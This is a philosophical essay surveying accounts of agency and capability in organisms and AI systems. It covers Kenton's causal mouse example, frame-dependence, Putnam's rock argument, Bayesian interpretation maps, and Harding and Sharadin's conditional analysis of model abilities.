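The remaining condition, *normativity*, is that the activity can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they aren't actions, because she isn't trying to achieve anything by them. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the warmth meets one of the kitten's own needs, but the kitten isn't acting, because the mother is doing the work. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions.

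Barandiaran and colleagues then describe a kind of organisation that would satisfy all three. An agent is a network of processes that depend on one another and would run down if separated, and it adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in ways that help keep some of those processes going. Its norms come from this fragility, because the network will stop unless certain things happen. A thermostat isn't an agent on this definition, because its parts don't sustain one another and it isn't harmed if the room freezes. The robot with stored movements and a trained model saved in a file fail the definition for the same reason.

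Barandiaran and colleagues don't require the processes an agent sustains to be biological. They can include habits and patterns of brain activity. This helps answer the objection that people sometimes act against their own survival, since a hunger striker might be sustaining a way of life at the expense of her body. It also makes the definition broader, because a trading program whose profits paid for the electricity and servers it ran on might satisfy it too.

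Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, also look for agency in a system's own dynamics, which they distinguish from an observer's "as-if" model of it. One of their examples is the bacterium *E. coli*, which reduces the activity of its respiration genes when the temperature rises. In its usual environment, warmth comes shortly before a loss of oxygen, so the bacterium is preparing for that loss before it happens. They contrast living systems, which generate their own goals, with artificial ones, which people design to meet goals chosen from outside. This contrast belongs to the historical account more than the structural one, because an exact duplicate of a designed system would have the same dynamics even if nobody had designed it.

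Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, allow that a system can be an agent even if its goal comes from someone else. A driverless car, for example, gets its destination from a passenger but works out the route and makes split-second decisions itself. They describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, including representing one's surroundings, planning, and learning from feedback, which a system can have to different degrees. On their view, even a sponge larva looking for a place to settle and a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room are agents of a limited kind.

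### Three classes of information processing

Chai and Railton think that adjusting to feedback is part of what makes a system's success its own rather than the result of luck or outside control. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) hold, similarly, that a system can be an agent only if its own activity changes how it processes information. They sort systems into three classes, using I for the input, R for the output and ε for random noise.

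A class I system only reacts:

R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t).

It multiplies its input by a number α, which can drift over time but never depends on the input. Apart from the noise, anyone who knew α could work out the input from the output.

A class II system applies a fixed transformation T, which can discard information and take account of earlier inputs:

R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t).

An example is the memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has already received.

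In a class III system, the transformation itself changes:

Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ and Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ).

After each output, a rule G updates the transformation T, so the next input is transformed differently. Kagan and colleagues simulated a memristor that slowly adjusts the strength and offset of its own input in response to its recent activity. When they fed a regular wave into an ordinary memristor and plotted its output against its input, the plot retraced the same loop on every cycle, whereas with the adaptive version the loop gradually moved. The classes describe how a system works internally, but in these simulations signs of them appear in its inputs and outputs.

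Kagan and colleagues claim only that class III processing is necessary for agency, not that it is enough. Thermostats are one test of the claim. The paper lists "classical on/off thermostats" under class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch a heater fully on or off, under class II.

The equations fit class II better. Suppose a thermostat turns the heater on below 19 degrees and off above 21, and in between leaves it as it was. Its output is the same at 5 degrees as at 15, so nobody could work out the temperature from it. At 20 degrees, its output depends on what happened earlier. The thermostat in the class I simulation avoids this problem only because a regular timer, not the temperature, switches it between its two settings. The inconsistency doesn't change the conclusion about ordinary thermostats, since neither class I nor class II is enough for agency.

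But Kagan and colleagues also say that a thermostat belongs to class I even if it adjusts its own threshold. A thermostat could save fuel by lowering its threshold by a tenth of a degree after every hour in which the heater ran, going from 20.0 degrees to 19.9 and then 19.8. Each output would change how the thermostat responds to the next temperature, which is all that the class III equations require. This example shows how little the class III condition excludes, though it doesn't refute the claim that agents must be in class III.

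Kagan and colleagues don't discuss a harder case, a trained network with frozen parameters. They put recurrent neural networks, which feed some of their internal activity back into the next step, in class III. Once the parameters are frozen, that activity still changes from step to step, but by a fixed rule. They put the ordinary memristor in class II because its resistance varies according to a fixed law. A frozen recurrent network should then be in class II as well, so on their account it couldn't be an agent.

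Language models raise the same difficulty. A frozen model is a fixed function from the whole conversation to the next piece of text, but if we treat it as a function from the user's latest message to a reply, it changes with every exchange, because the model's earlier replies are part of the text it works from. The problem extends beyond networks. Since the rule G is itself fixed, anyone can describe a class III system as a class II system in which T is one more internal state. The classification therefore needs a principled way to tell a changing state from a changing rule.

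Agency probably doesn't require lasting change either. Suppose a drug stops all lasting change in a woman's brain for ten minutes but spares the temporary activity that lets her keep track of what she is doing. She starts making tea, finds that the milk is off, and drinks the tea black. It would be odd to say that she stopped being an agent for those ten minutes. If her temporary activity is enough to put her in class III, a frozen model that keeps track of a conversation seems to belong there too.

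### Adapting to different consequences

The woman leaves out the milk because adding it would now have a different result. Kenton and colleagues define agency by this sort of sensitivity. An agent, on their definition, is a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions based on the available information) if its actions had different effects. This definition excludes the rock that blocks a pipe.

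They illustrate it with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and decides (D) to go left or right. There is ice on the floor, so its final position (X) is the one it chose with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Its decision affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese, so the causal graph is

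D → X → U.

The graph would be the same for a clockwork mouse that always turned right. To tell the two mice apart, Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism variable* for each variable in the graph. The one for D is the mouse's decision rule, the one for X is the slipperiness p, and the one for U is the cheese's usual location q. If the mouse is an agent, arrows also run from p and q to its decision rule.

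An experimenter can test for these arrows. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.30. Suppose she changes q to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left. The two chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese should start going left. They also swap if she leaves the cheese alone and changes the ice so that p is 0.25, because a mouse that sets off to the left will then usually slide to the right. A real mouse that has learned about the changes will switch in both cases, while the clockwork one will keep turning right.

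The experimenter has to keep each change in place over many trials so that the mouse can learn. If she moves the cheese once without warning, even a very clever mouse will go to the usual square.

This method tests whether the consequences of an action help to determine the rule for choosing it. It differs from plain prediction, because someone who had only watched the two mice turn right would predict both equally well. It also differs from plain inspection of parts, because the experimenter never has to open the mouse and would draw the same arrows for a robot that calculated its chances quite differently. An ideal predictor could forecast the results of all these experiments, so a broad enough predictive account might agree with the definition about every case. But the definition refers only to interventions and their effects, which would be the same even if nobody predicted anything.

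An ordinary thermostat fails the test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn the cooler on when the room is cold, though its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is an agent only when taken together with the process that created it. They say the same about a policy that a network has learned from rewards. Once the policy is frozen, it generally won't adapt to a change in what its actions do, although further training would have changed it.

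That seems right for a network that has learned one route through one maze, but it is less clear for a language model that operates a computer. Suppose a user tells the model that the button marked "Save" now deletes the file, and the model stops pressing it. Its parameters haven't changed, so one could say that it is following the same policy with new information, but one could say the same about people. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because we adapt when someone tells us in ordinary language that our actions will have different consequences. If changing behaviour in response to being told this counts as adapting for a person, it is hard to see why it shouldn't count for the model.

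### Selected functions and Swampman

If the creation process counts as part of the system, whether a plant has a purpose depends on the plant's past. Natural selection would not have favoured thorny plants if thorns had attracted grazing animals instead of keeping them away. Like a thermostat together with its designers, a line of plants together with natural selection therefore adapts to the consequences of having thorns. But that adaptation happened long ago, and a single plant cannot change the thorns it has.

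The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed the best-known theory of this kind in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). In simplified form, something has the function of doing F if it descends by copying from earlier things that did F, and it exists partly because they did F. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, so only pumping is the heart's function.

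The theory explains how something can have a function it fails to perform. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, which is why we call it diseased. The function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, even though very few do. Having a function therefore differs from having a capacity, since the diseased heart has the function of pumping but not the capacity. Some capacities also aren't functions. Every healthy heart can thump, for example, but thumping isn't its function.

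The philosopher Donald Davidson tested the importance of history with a thought experiment in "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical duplicate of him. This Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends in English, and seems to write philosophy articles. Nobody can tell the difference, but Davidson held that Swampman can't recognise the friends, since he has never met them, and doesn't mean anything by "house", since he never learned the word from anyone or applied it to a house.

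In her 1984 book, Millikan had already reached a conclusion similar to Davidson's. She wrote that a being that formed by accident as your exact double would have no beliefs or intentions, because it would have the wrong evolutionary history. Davidson's reason concerns what an individual has learned during its life, while Millikan's theory also depends on its ancestors' history.

Many people find this impossible to accept. If Swampman steps round a puddle, he seems to be doing it to keep his feet dry. We can predict this by taking the intentional stance, and the same things happen in his brain as would have happened in Davidson's. Millikan replies that she is proposing a theory of what functions are, as chemists did when they said that water is H₂O, rather than analysing what people mean by words like "function". An odd verdict about something that never happens is therefore only weak evidence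 against her theory. The definition that Block attacked can't be defended this way, because he took it to be a claim about the concept of intelligence.

Block considers his machine unintelligent because of its elementary processing, not its history. His remark that it displays only the intelligence of its programmers seems to give a historical reason, but he says in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it. By that standard, Swampman should be as intelligent as Davidson, since the same processing goes on inside both.

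Functions can also be explained without history. In "Functional Analysis" (1975), the philosopher Robert Cummins explained a part's function by what it contributes to some capacity of the whole. Swampman's heart keeps his blood moving, so on this approach its function is pumping from the moment lightning creates him.

### Two networks with the same parameters

Suppose that a company trains a network to translate French into English, and that a random number generator happens to produce exactly the same parameters. For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, the chance of this is about one in 10 to the power of 4.8 billion. But if it did happen, the two networks would give the same output for every prompt when run in the same way.

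On the historical account, only the trained network has the function of translating. Training adjusts one set of parameters instead of choosing among many offspring, so it isn't quite natural selection, but the parameters are there because they reduced translation errors. If both networks give "dog" for "chat", only the trained one has made a mistake, because the chance network has no function to fail at. On Davidson's view, the chance network's English sentences would mean nothing unless a reader supplied the meaning.

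Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the trained network and the randomly generated one are classified the same way if we consider only the frozen networks, but differently if we include the processes that created them. If French words had meant something else, training would have produced different parameters, while the random number generator's output would not have changed.

None of this is a good reason to say that the chance network *can't* translate. A tourist could use either network to find her hotel. The historical account seems right about purpose and error but wrong about capacity, because it would make one network able to translate and the other unable, even though nothing in their parameters or outputs would explain the difference. History is also a poor guide to everything a trained network can do. If an ability had no effect on the errors that training was reducing, training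 gave it no function, but the network would still have the ability, just as a heart makes a thumping sound that has no function.

When a company copies its model onto a new server, nobody trains the copy. But unlike the chance network, the copy has its parameters because the original had them, so on Millikan's theory it inherits the original's function.

History matters as evidence even to someone who thinks that only structure makes an attribution correct. Suppose a tester of the box with a table of sums knows that a fault filled its memory with numbers drawn at random from the 199 possible sums, 0 to 198. Three hundred right answers would be an extraordinary coincidence, but they would be no evidence about the other entries, and the next answer would still have a 1 in 199 chance of being right. If she knew instead that a manufacturer had filled the table to give sums, she could reasonably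 expect the next answer to be right, even if the two tables were identical.

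## Whether dependence on a frame is dependence on an observer

Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat as an agent only if the system includes the process that created it, so their verdict depends on where we draw the system's boundary. Abel and colleagues argue that every judgement about agency depends on choices of this kind, which they describe as arbitrary. They call a set of such choices a *frame*. Whether a system is an agent therefore seems to be up to whoever chooses the frame.

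### Four choices

Abel and colleagues start from the 2009 definition of agency by Barandiaran and colleagues, which they divide into four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that nobody can check any of these conditions without first making a choice that the system doesn't determine.

To illustrate the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, they borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. When a person holds a stick, we might count it as part of her or as part of her surroundings, depending on what she is doing with it. The same choice arises in software. If a program learns by trial and error and uses a neural network to process what it observes, we could take the agent to be the whole network plus a random number generator, or only the network's last few layers. The choice can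 change the answers to other questions, including which policy would be best for the agent.

We also choose what to treat as the source of an action. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, we could say that the wall acts by falling, although the energy came from the ball and its operator. A bird that flaps its wings seems more clearly to be acting. Abel and colleagues turn to the causal definition of agency for such cases, but they point out that its results depend on which variables we include. For instance, the mouse on the ice and the clockwork mouse have the same graph until we add variables for the mechanisms.

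Goals are harder still, because we can treat any system as if it had one. A rock might have the goal of rolling downhill, and a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees might have the goal of doing so. Abel and colleagues support this with a result from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a *reward function* scores what happens and a program learns to get the highest total. If the reward is always zero, every action does equally well, so any behaviour is optimal for that reward function. To say which goal a system really has, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or Dennett's test of how useful the attribution is.

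Their example for adaptation is a program with a fixed rule for what to do in each situation. Its output changes with the situation, so it is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on a frame because each of its conditions does. They describe the argument as purely philosophical and leave a precise definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work.

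### Walking on a train

Velocity depends on a frame too. If a passenger walks towards the front of a train at 5 kilometres an hour while the train travels at 100, her speed is 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the track. Her speed isn't fully specified without a frame. But relative to the track it is 105 whatever anyone believes, and it would be 105 even if nobody measured it.

If agency is like this, "the thermostat is an agent" is short for a longer statement that also specifies a boundary, a set of variables, and standards for goals and adaptation. People choose which longer statement to consider, but that choice doesn't determine whether the statement is true. So dependence on a frame doesn't by itself make agency depend on an observer.

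We can check for dependence on an observer by holding the frame fixed and changing the observer. If Abel and colleagues are right, the verdict should stay the same. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), defend a view on which it can change. They draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is a status people give to one another or to things, and that it can vary with the observer and the social or legal setting. One study they cite found that some people who talked to a chatbot regarded it as an agent and others didn't. That shows only that *attributions* of agency vary, which nobody denies. Their view is more plausible for accountability, which is their main concern, since a society can decide whom to hold accountable much as it decides who may drive. They worry that companies will use talk of "agentic" models to shift blame from themselves to the models.

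A frame can also describe an observer, for example by specifying the prior knowledge that Orseau and colleagues' odds depend on. But those odds are the same for everyone who starts from that knowledge.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) repeats Barandiaran and colleagues' regress argument against boundaries that an observer supplies. The distinction between frames and observers also helps answer this argument. The regress is a problem if a boundary exists only once somebody draws it, but a boundary in a frame can exist before then, just as places were north of the equator before anyone drew the equator on a map.

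### How free the choices are

The comparison with velocity has limits. We can convert the passenger's speed from one frame to the other by adding the speed of the train, but nobody has given a rule for converting judgments about agency between frames.

Abel and colleagues seem to use "arbitrary" to mean that the system doesn't determine the choice of frame, which is weaker than saying that all frames are equally good. For example, a car's motion doesn't determine which frame a speed limit should use, but the purpose of the law makes the road the right one, so a driver can't defend herself by saying that she was at rest relative to her car.

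In several of Abel and colleagues' examples, people who use different frames are answering different questions. A woman can knock an apple off a high branch with a stick but not without it, so anyone who includes the stick in the system is asking about a different thing. Abel and colleagues expect this reply and say that their argument doesn't depend only on where the boundary is drawn. But a similar reply works for adaptation. The fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, and the rule itself never changes. Two people who know both facts can disagree only about what "adaptive" means.

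Goals are different, because two observers can agree about the boundary and about what a goal is, and still attribute different goals to the same system. Even so, the system limits which goals they can correctly attribute to it. If a dog comes to the kitchen every evening at six, it may want its dinner or the warmth of the stove, and serving dinner in the hall for a week will usually show which. Abel and colleagues note that behaviour leaves the reward function undetermined *without intervention*. If we turn the broken thermostat's dial to 17 and the thermostat still heats the room to 20, it doesn't have the goal of matching the dial.

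No experiment can exclude the zero reward function, because it fits every possible behaviour. We can still reject it by requiring that a goal rule out at least some behaviour, which is hardly arbitrary. The broken thermostat's supposed goal of 20 degrees meets this requirement, since it rules out setting the room to 21. We can exclude that goal with a stricter standard, such as requiring that a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. People can reasonably disagree about whether to adopt that standard, so the observer has some freedom here.

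Frame-dependence doesn't imply that every verdict changes with the frame. Abel and colleagues limit their claims about the separate conditions to "nearly all" or "many" systems, and a dog chasing a rabbit probably counts as an agent by any standard anyone would seriously propose. Their main claim, that agency is relative to a frame, can still be true, just as the speed of light is relative to a frame even though it is the same in every frame that moves at a constant velocity.

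Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose frames by how well they predict or explain, which would extend Dennett's stance. The choice would depend on the observer if we judge frames by how well they help a particular predictor, but not if we judge them by something like the length of the shortest description. Abel and colleagues leave open which principle is right.

### A property of perspective

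Kagan and colleagues object in a footnote that this view makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself", and so not an objective feature of the system. The best reply is that a feature can be objective without belonging to a thing in isolation. A train has a velocity only relative to something else, but its velocity relative to the track is as objective as its mass.

Abel and colleagues could add that the three classes of information processing also need a frame, because to apply the equations we have to decide what the system is and what counts as its input and output. Kagan and colleagues admit that the boundary between a system and its environment can be fuzzy, especially when one information-processing system operates inside another, as in all living things. The thermostat that lowers its own threshold after every hour of heating changes its rule through its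 own activity, as class III requires, but only if we draw the boundary around the whole device. If we leave out the part that makes the adjustment, something outside the system changes its rule.

The objection still has some force because Kagan and colleagues are worried about ethics, particularly about people wrongly treating systems as responsible or as deserving moral concern. A speed limit works because speed is legally defined relative to the road. If our obligations to a system depended on whether it was an agent, we would also need to know which frame to use, and nobody has yet specified one.

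### A rock that runs every program

Philosophers had a similar dispute about computation. If having a mind means running the right program, it matters which programs a thing runs. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object runs every program of a certain simple kind. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) sets out the argument and replies to it.

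A *finite-state automaton* has a limited number of states and a rule that specifies which state follows which. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B. From 12:00 to 12:07, any rock is constantly affected by its surroundings, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. If we group all its states from the odd-numbered minutes as "a" and all those from the even-numbered minutes as "b", the rock goes through the sequence abababa, which matches the automaton's ABABABA. With a different grouping, it would match a different automaton. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1990, in less detail, that his wall could count as running the word processor WordStar, and that computational descriptions therefore depend on the observer.

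Chalmers objects that the rock doesn't satisfy the right conditionals. He doesn't object to the strange groupings, because he doubts that anyone can draw a suitable objective line between natural and unnatural states. For a thing to run the automaton, it must be true that if it were in state A it would go into state B, however it came to be in A. The rock went from A to B under that day's conditions, but with a little more sunshine it might have gone into a state that belongs to neither group. Most automata also have states that a given run never reaches. If the rule also takes C to D, something about the rock must make it true that it would go from C to D, and Putnam doesn't even specify which states of the rock C and D are. He has matched only a *trace* of the automaton, the series of states it goes through on one run, which falls short of running the automaton in the way that a record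 of three hundred correct sums falls short of an ability to add.

However, Chalmers shows that his objection is easy to get round. Suppose the rock contains a clock (a part that reliably passes through a fixed series of states) and a dial (a part that stays wherever someone sets it). The successive clock states can stand for the run that starts from A when the dial is at 1 and the run that starts from C when it is at 2, with further dial positions for any states still missing. All the required conditionals are then true. Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, since each state can lead to only one other.

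Adding inputs rules out most rocks, because the object must now give the right output for each series of inputs. But an object that does this and also has a dial and a complete record of its inputs runs every automaton that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Chalmers imagines one machine that displays zero for every number and another that works out whether each number is prime and then displays zero either way. If the first machine has a dial and keeps a list of the numbers it has received, it counts as running the second machine's program, although it never tests whether a number is prime.

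His solution is to use automata whose states have parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and each region must change as the program requires for every combination of the other regions' states. Hardly anything passes this test by accident. In the circuit box, each carry travels from one unit to the next on its own wire, and changing the signal on that wire changes the next digit as the procedure requires. The table box has no wires that do this, so it doesn't run that procedure, even though it displays the same sums. This difference doesn't depend on how anyone describes the boxes.

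Chalmers admits that the definition still includes some false cases. In one, every part of the system stores a complete record of the previous states of all the parts. With three parts, such a system triples in size at every step, so after a hundred steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. No real system could work like this, but Chalmers thinks the definition should still exclude it and leaves open how to do so.

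Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies to Chalmers with a weaker version of Putnam's result, that over a limited period every open system goes through the trace of an automaton running a program. This may matter for consciousness. Chalmers cites Tim Maudlin's doubt that blocking an idle connection could change what a system is experiencing. But idle connections matter for capacities. If someone cuts the wire for the last carry while the circuit box is adding 2 and 3, the box still displays 5, but it can no longer add 60 and 70.

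Chalmers accepts that computational descriptions depend on the observer in a weak sense. One system can run several programs, and an observer can choose which to talk about, but she doesn't decide whether the system runs them. Shagrir argues that even under theories like Chalmers's, the laws of nature allow a single system to run several complex automata at once. If running the right automaton is enough for a mind, the system might have several minds. Chalmers likewise says that a computer running two sophisticated AI programs might have two minds, and suggests attributing each mind to the system paired with a program. This makes minds relative to something like a frame, but both minds would exist whichever program an observer was interested in.

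### Beliefs that must follow Bayes' rule

Interpretation maps put similar limits on the beliefs that an observer can attribute to a system. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) define an *interpretation map* as assigning each internal state of a machine a belief, which consists of probabilities for the possible states of an outside world. The observer chooses the map and a model of how that world produces the machine's inputs. But whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the belief assigned to that state must be the one that Bayes' rule gives for the old belief and the input.

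One of their machines is a counter that goes up by 1 for each input of +1 and down by 1 for each −1. We can interpret it as inferring which of two coins produces its inputs. The first coin gives +1 three-quarters of the time, and the second gives −1 three-quarters of the time. Each +1 therefore triples the odds on the first coin, and each −1 divides them by three. If a count of 0 stands for even odds, a count of 1 must stand for 75 per cent confidence in the first coin, and a count of 2 for 90 per cent. An observer who keeps this model but says that 2 stands for 80 per cent breaks the rule.

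The counter's structure also rules out some models entirely. Suppose she says it is estimating the bias of a single coin, with every bias equally likely at the start. After two +1s, the probability of another +1 should be 3/4. After three +1s and one −1, it should be 2/3. But the counter shows 2 in both cases, and one state can't stand for two different beliefs. A machine that kept separate totals for the two inputs could have either this interpretation or the two-coin one, which needs only the difference between the totals.

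Whether an interpretation fits a machine is therefore an empirical question, as Virgo and colleagues point out, but conflicting interpretations can all fit. The counter would fit equally well with coins that land one way 60 per cent of the time, and a count of 2 would then stand for about 69 per cent. Every machine also has a trivial interpretation, on which it has the same belief in every state. A machine with finitely many states has only trivial interpretations if any state can follow any other whatever the input, because by Bayes' rule, the belief must then be the same throughout.

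The definition also allows any belief after an input that one had considered impossible, because Bayes' rule doesn't determine what to believe in that case. So if the machine's response to an input doesn't fit an observer's interpretation, she can sometimes keep the interpretation by supposing that the machine had been certain it would never receive that input.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, by Biehl and Virgo, adds goals and actions. In every state, the machine must take the action that is best for the goal, given the belief assigned to that state. Suppose the counter also bets on one of the two coins, and the observer says that it wants to win. Her interpretation holds only if the counter bets on the first coin whenever it is above zero and on the second whenever it is below. If it does the opposite, an interpretation on which it wants to lose will fit instead. A reward function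 that is zero everywhere will fit any pattern of bets. In this example, the machine's workings limit the beliefs an observer can attribute to it much more than the goals.

Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a system together with an interpretation of this kind, which resembles Chalmers's pairing of a system with a program. They take the machine's boundary for granted by fixing its inputs and outputs in advance. The test then depends only on how the machine changes state and what it outputs. A perfect duplicate of the machine would fit the same interpretations in any surroundings, even if the beliefs were false there, as the counter's beliefs about coins would be in a world without coins.

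When several interpretations fit, Virgo and colleagues allow that something outside the machine could decide between them, such as evidence that its designer intended one or that evolution selected for it. The right interpretation would then depend on the machine's history as well as its structure. But if lightning had assembled the counter by accident, there might be no fact about whether a count of 2 stood for 90 per cent or 69 per cent, and an observer could choose either, as she could with Dennett's two interpretations of Ella.

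## What it is for a trained model to be able to do something

Someone who tests a trained model usually wants to know what it can do, not which beliefs an observer can attribute to it. To apply the conditional analysis of ability, she needs to know what "trying" means for a language model. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) proposes a meaning that a tester can check and bases a definition of capability on it. The paper takes no position on whether models are agents.

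On Harding and Sharadin's account, a tester first decides what counts as doing the task. To test addition, she might take every pair of positive two-digit numbers as a *query* and count an output as a success if it is the right sum. She also needs a *prompting strategy*, a rule that turns each query into text, so that 23 and 34 become "What is 23 + 34?" Harding and Sharadin count the prompting strategy as a background condition, along with the software that splits text into fragments and the procedure that picks each new fragment from the model's scores, so the model itself is only the function that produces those scores.

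### Three requirements

Harding and Sharadin imagine a man called Kevin who may be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. He could judge one vase correctly by luck, so their first requirement for being able to do something is *reliability*. They illustrate it with an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores the prompt and picks each fragment of its output at random from equally likely options. UNIFORM could write anything a language model writes. But if there are 50,000 fragments and each answer takes one of them, it has a 1 in 50,000 chance of getting a sum right and about a 1 in 10⁴⁷ chance of getting ten right in a row. Harding and Sharadin say that very few claims about what UNIFORM is able to do are true, even though there is a sense in which it "can" output the right answers. The reliability we require depends on the task, and a single occurrence of some harmful outputs may be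 enough to worry about.

They also require an account to separate *competence*, the ability itself, from *performance*, its display on a particular occasion. Kevin can still tell forgeries from originals, even if the room is currently too dark for him to do it. Similarly, adding worked examples to the prompt or changing how the text is split into fragments often improves a model's results without changing its parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that can't answer in the format a test requires but assigns suitable probabilities to the possible answers.

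These two requirements suggest a simple definition: a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some background conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most researchers have something like this in mind, but they themselves reject it because it counts coincidental success as ability. Kevin might have memorised the labels of the vases in the test, or might be picking out the most worn ones, which happen to be the forgeries. Similarly, BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from others, largely by using shortcuts such as answering yes when the sentences shared enough words. It did worse on examples that researchers built so that these shortcuts would fail.

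Their own definition adds a condition, so that a model can do a task if and only if there are some background conditions under which, reliably across the queries, the model succeeds if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. They call this the *conditional analysis of model abilities*, and for convenience they describe such an output as the model "trying" to do the task. Carro and colleagues adopt the definition in their framework for evaluations.

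### Twenty-three plus thirty-four

Harding and Sharadin suggest testing whether an output is directed at a task by changing the prompt. The output should change if the edit matters to the task and stay the same if it doesn't.

Suppose a model answers "What is 23 + 34?" with 57. If it is adding, it should answer 58 when the tester replaces 23 with 24, and it should still answer 57 when she asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". When she changes the numbers, she must choose ones that change the right answer, because even a perfect adder would still answer 57 if she asked for 24 + 33.

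Suppose the prompt is "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model again answers 57, but it will probably do so for 24 + 34 as well. A better explanation is that it is repeating the number it was given, and the tester can check this by changing the 57 in the instruction to 61. In another of their examples, the instruction asks for a random number between 50 and 60, and the model happens to choose 57. This output fails the other half of the test, because rewording the question is likely to change it. If the model is equally likely to pick each of the eleven numbers, one rewording would leave the answer the same one time in eleven, so the tester should try several.

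The tester discards outputs that fail the test instead of counting them as mistakes, because a model that obeys an instruction to say 57 may still add well when asked to.

Requiring reliability would rule out a model that always says 57, since only 38 of the 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers add up to 57. But it would not rule out a model that can only copy numbers, because the simple definition lets the tester use any prompting strategy, including one that works out each sum and puts it in the instruction. For 23 and 34 the prompt would begin "Whatever I ask, output 57", and for 40 and 41 it would begin "Whatever I ask, output 81". The model would then get all 8,100 sums right, and the simple definition would imply that it can add. The conditional analysis avoids this result, provided the tester changes the question and leaves the instruction alone. If she also generated a new instruction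 for 24 and 34, the model could still answer correctly by copying.

### What the observer chooses

Somebody has to decide what counts as "adding", such as which numbers to include and how much error to allow, and some choices are better than others. Testing Kevin's ability to recognise Ming forgeries on vases from another dynasty is a poor choice unless the two kinds are similar enough. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recommends borrowing standards from psychological testing to decide when a score supports a claim about a model's capability, but warns against simply giving models tests designed for people.

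Someone also has to decide what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin regard this as largely a matter of convention, and suggest including whatever stays fixed across all the evaluations. They identify a model by its parameters and architecture, "in other words, by the function they compute", but these are different standards. Two networks with different parameters can compute the same function, as the circuit box and the box with the complete table do. If the function alone identified a model, the two boxes would be the same model, and it would make no sense to ask which of them really adds.

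These choices, like the choice of a frame, determine the tester's question, not its answer. The phrase "best explained" is harder to treat this way. Harding and Sharadin judge an explanation by how well it predicts what the model would do in different circumstances, and they acknowledge a resemblance to Dennett's approach. But two explanations sometimes make the same predictions.

For example, suppose a model adds the units and the tens separately and never carries. It gives 57 for 23 + 34, changes its answer to 58 when 23 becomes 24, and isn't affected by rewording. It also gives 52 for 27 + 35, which should be 62. This wrong answer passes the same two checks, since it changes to 53 when 27 becomes 28 and rewording doesn't affect it. By the behavioural test, the model is therefore trying to add and sometimes failing. It is right for 55 per cent of pairs, because 55 of the 100 combinations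 of final digits add up to nine or less. That isn't reliable, so we would conclude that it can't add.

Someone else could say that the model's outputs are directed at adding each column separately, a task at which it never fails. On this description, it has made no attempts at ordinary addition, so the tester should discard all its outputs, and she learns nothing about whether it can add. Both descriptions fit every answer the model would give, so any reason to prefer one has to come from something else, such as the model's training history. The first seems more natural if its developers trained it on correct sums, and the second if they trained it on sums without carrying.

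### What the outputs leave open

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that no behavioural test can separate two capabilities that would produce the same outputs under all background conditions. They suspect that understanding language and being sensitive to which words occur together may be two such capabilities. To decide what best explains an output, a researcher may therefore have to look inside the model and change its internal representations. In the model that never carries, she could look for an internal signal that a carry is due. If the model computed the signal and then lost it, that would suggest a failed attempt at addition.

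Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, discusses a stricter rule that some scientists recommend: behaviour is evidence of a cognitive capability only if some theoretical feature of the system justifies the inference. Harding and Sharadin accept behaviour as evidence without this condition, and examine the system's internals when behaviour doesn't rule out rival explanations.

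The behavioural test also requires changes to the input that don't matter to the task, and sometimes there aren't any. The keypads on the two sealed boxes accept only numbers, so a tester can't reword a question without asking a different one. Harding and Sharadin see the same problem in translation, where almost any change to a sentence may matter.

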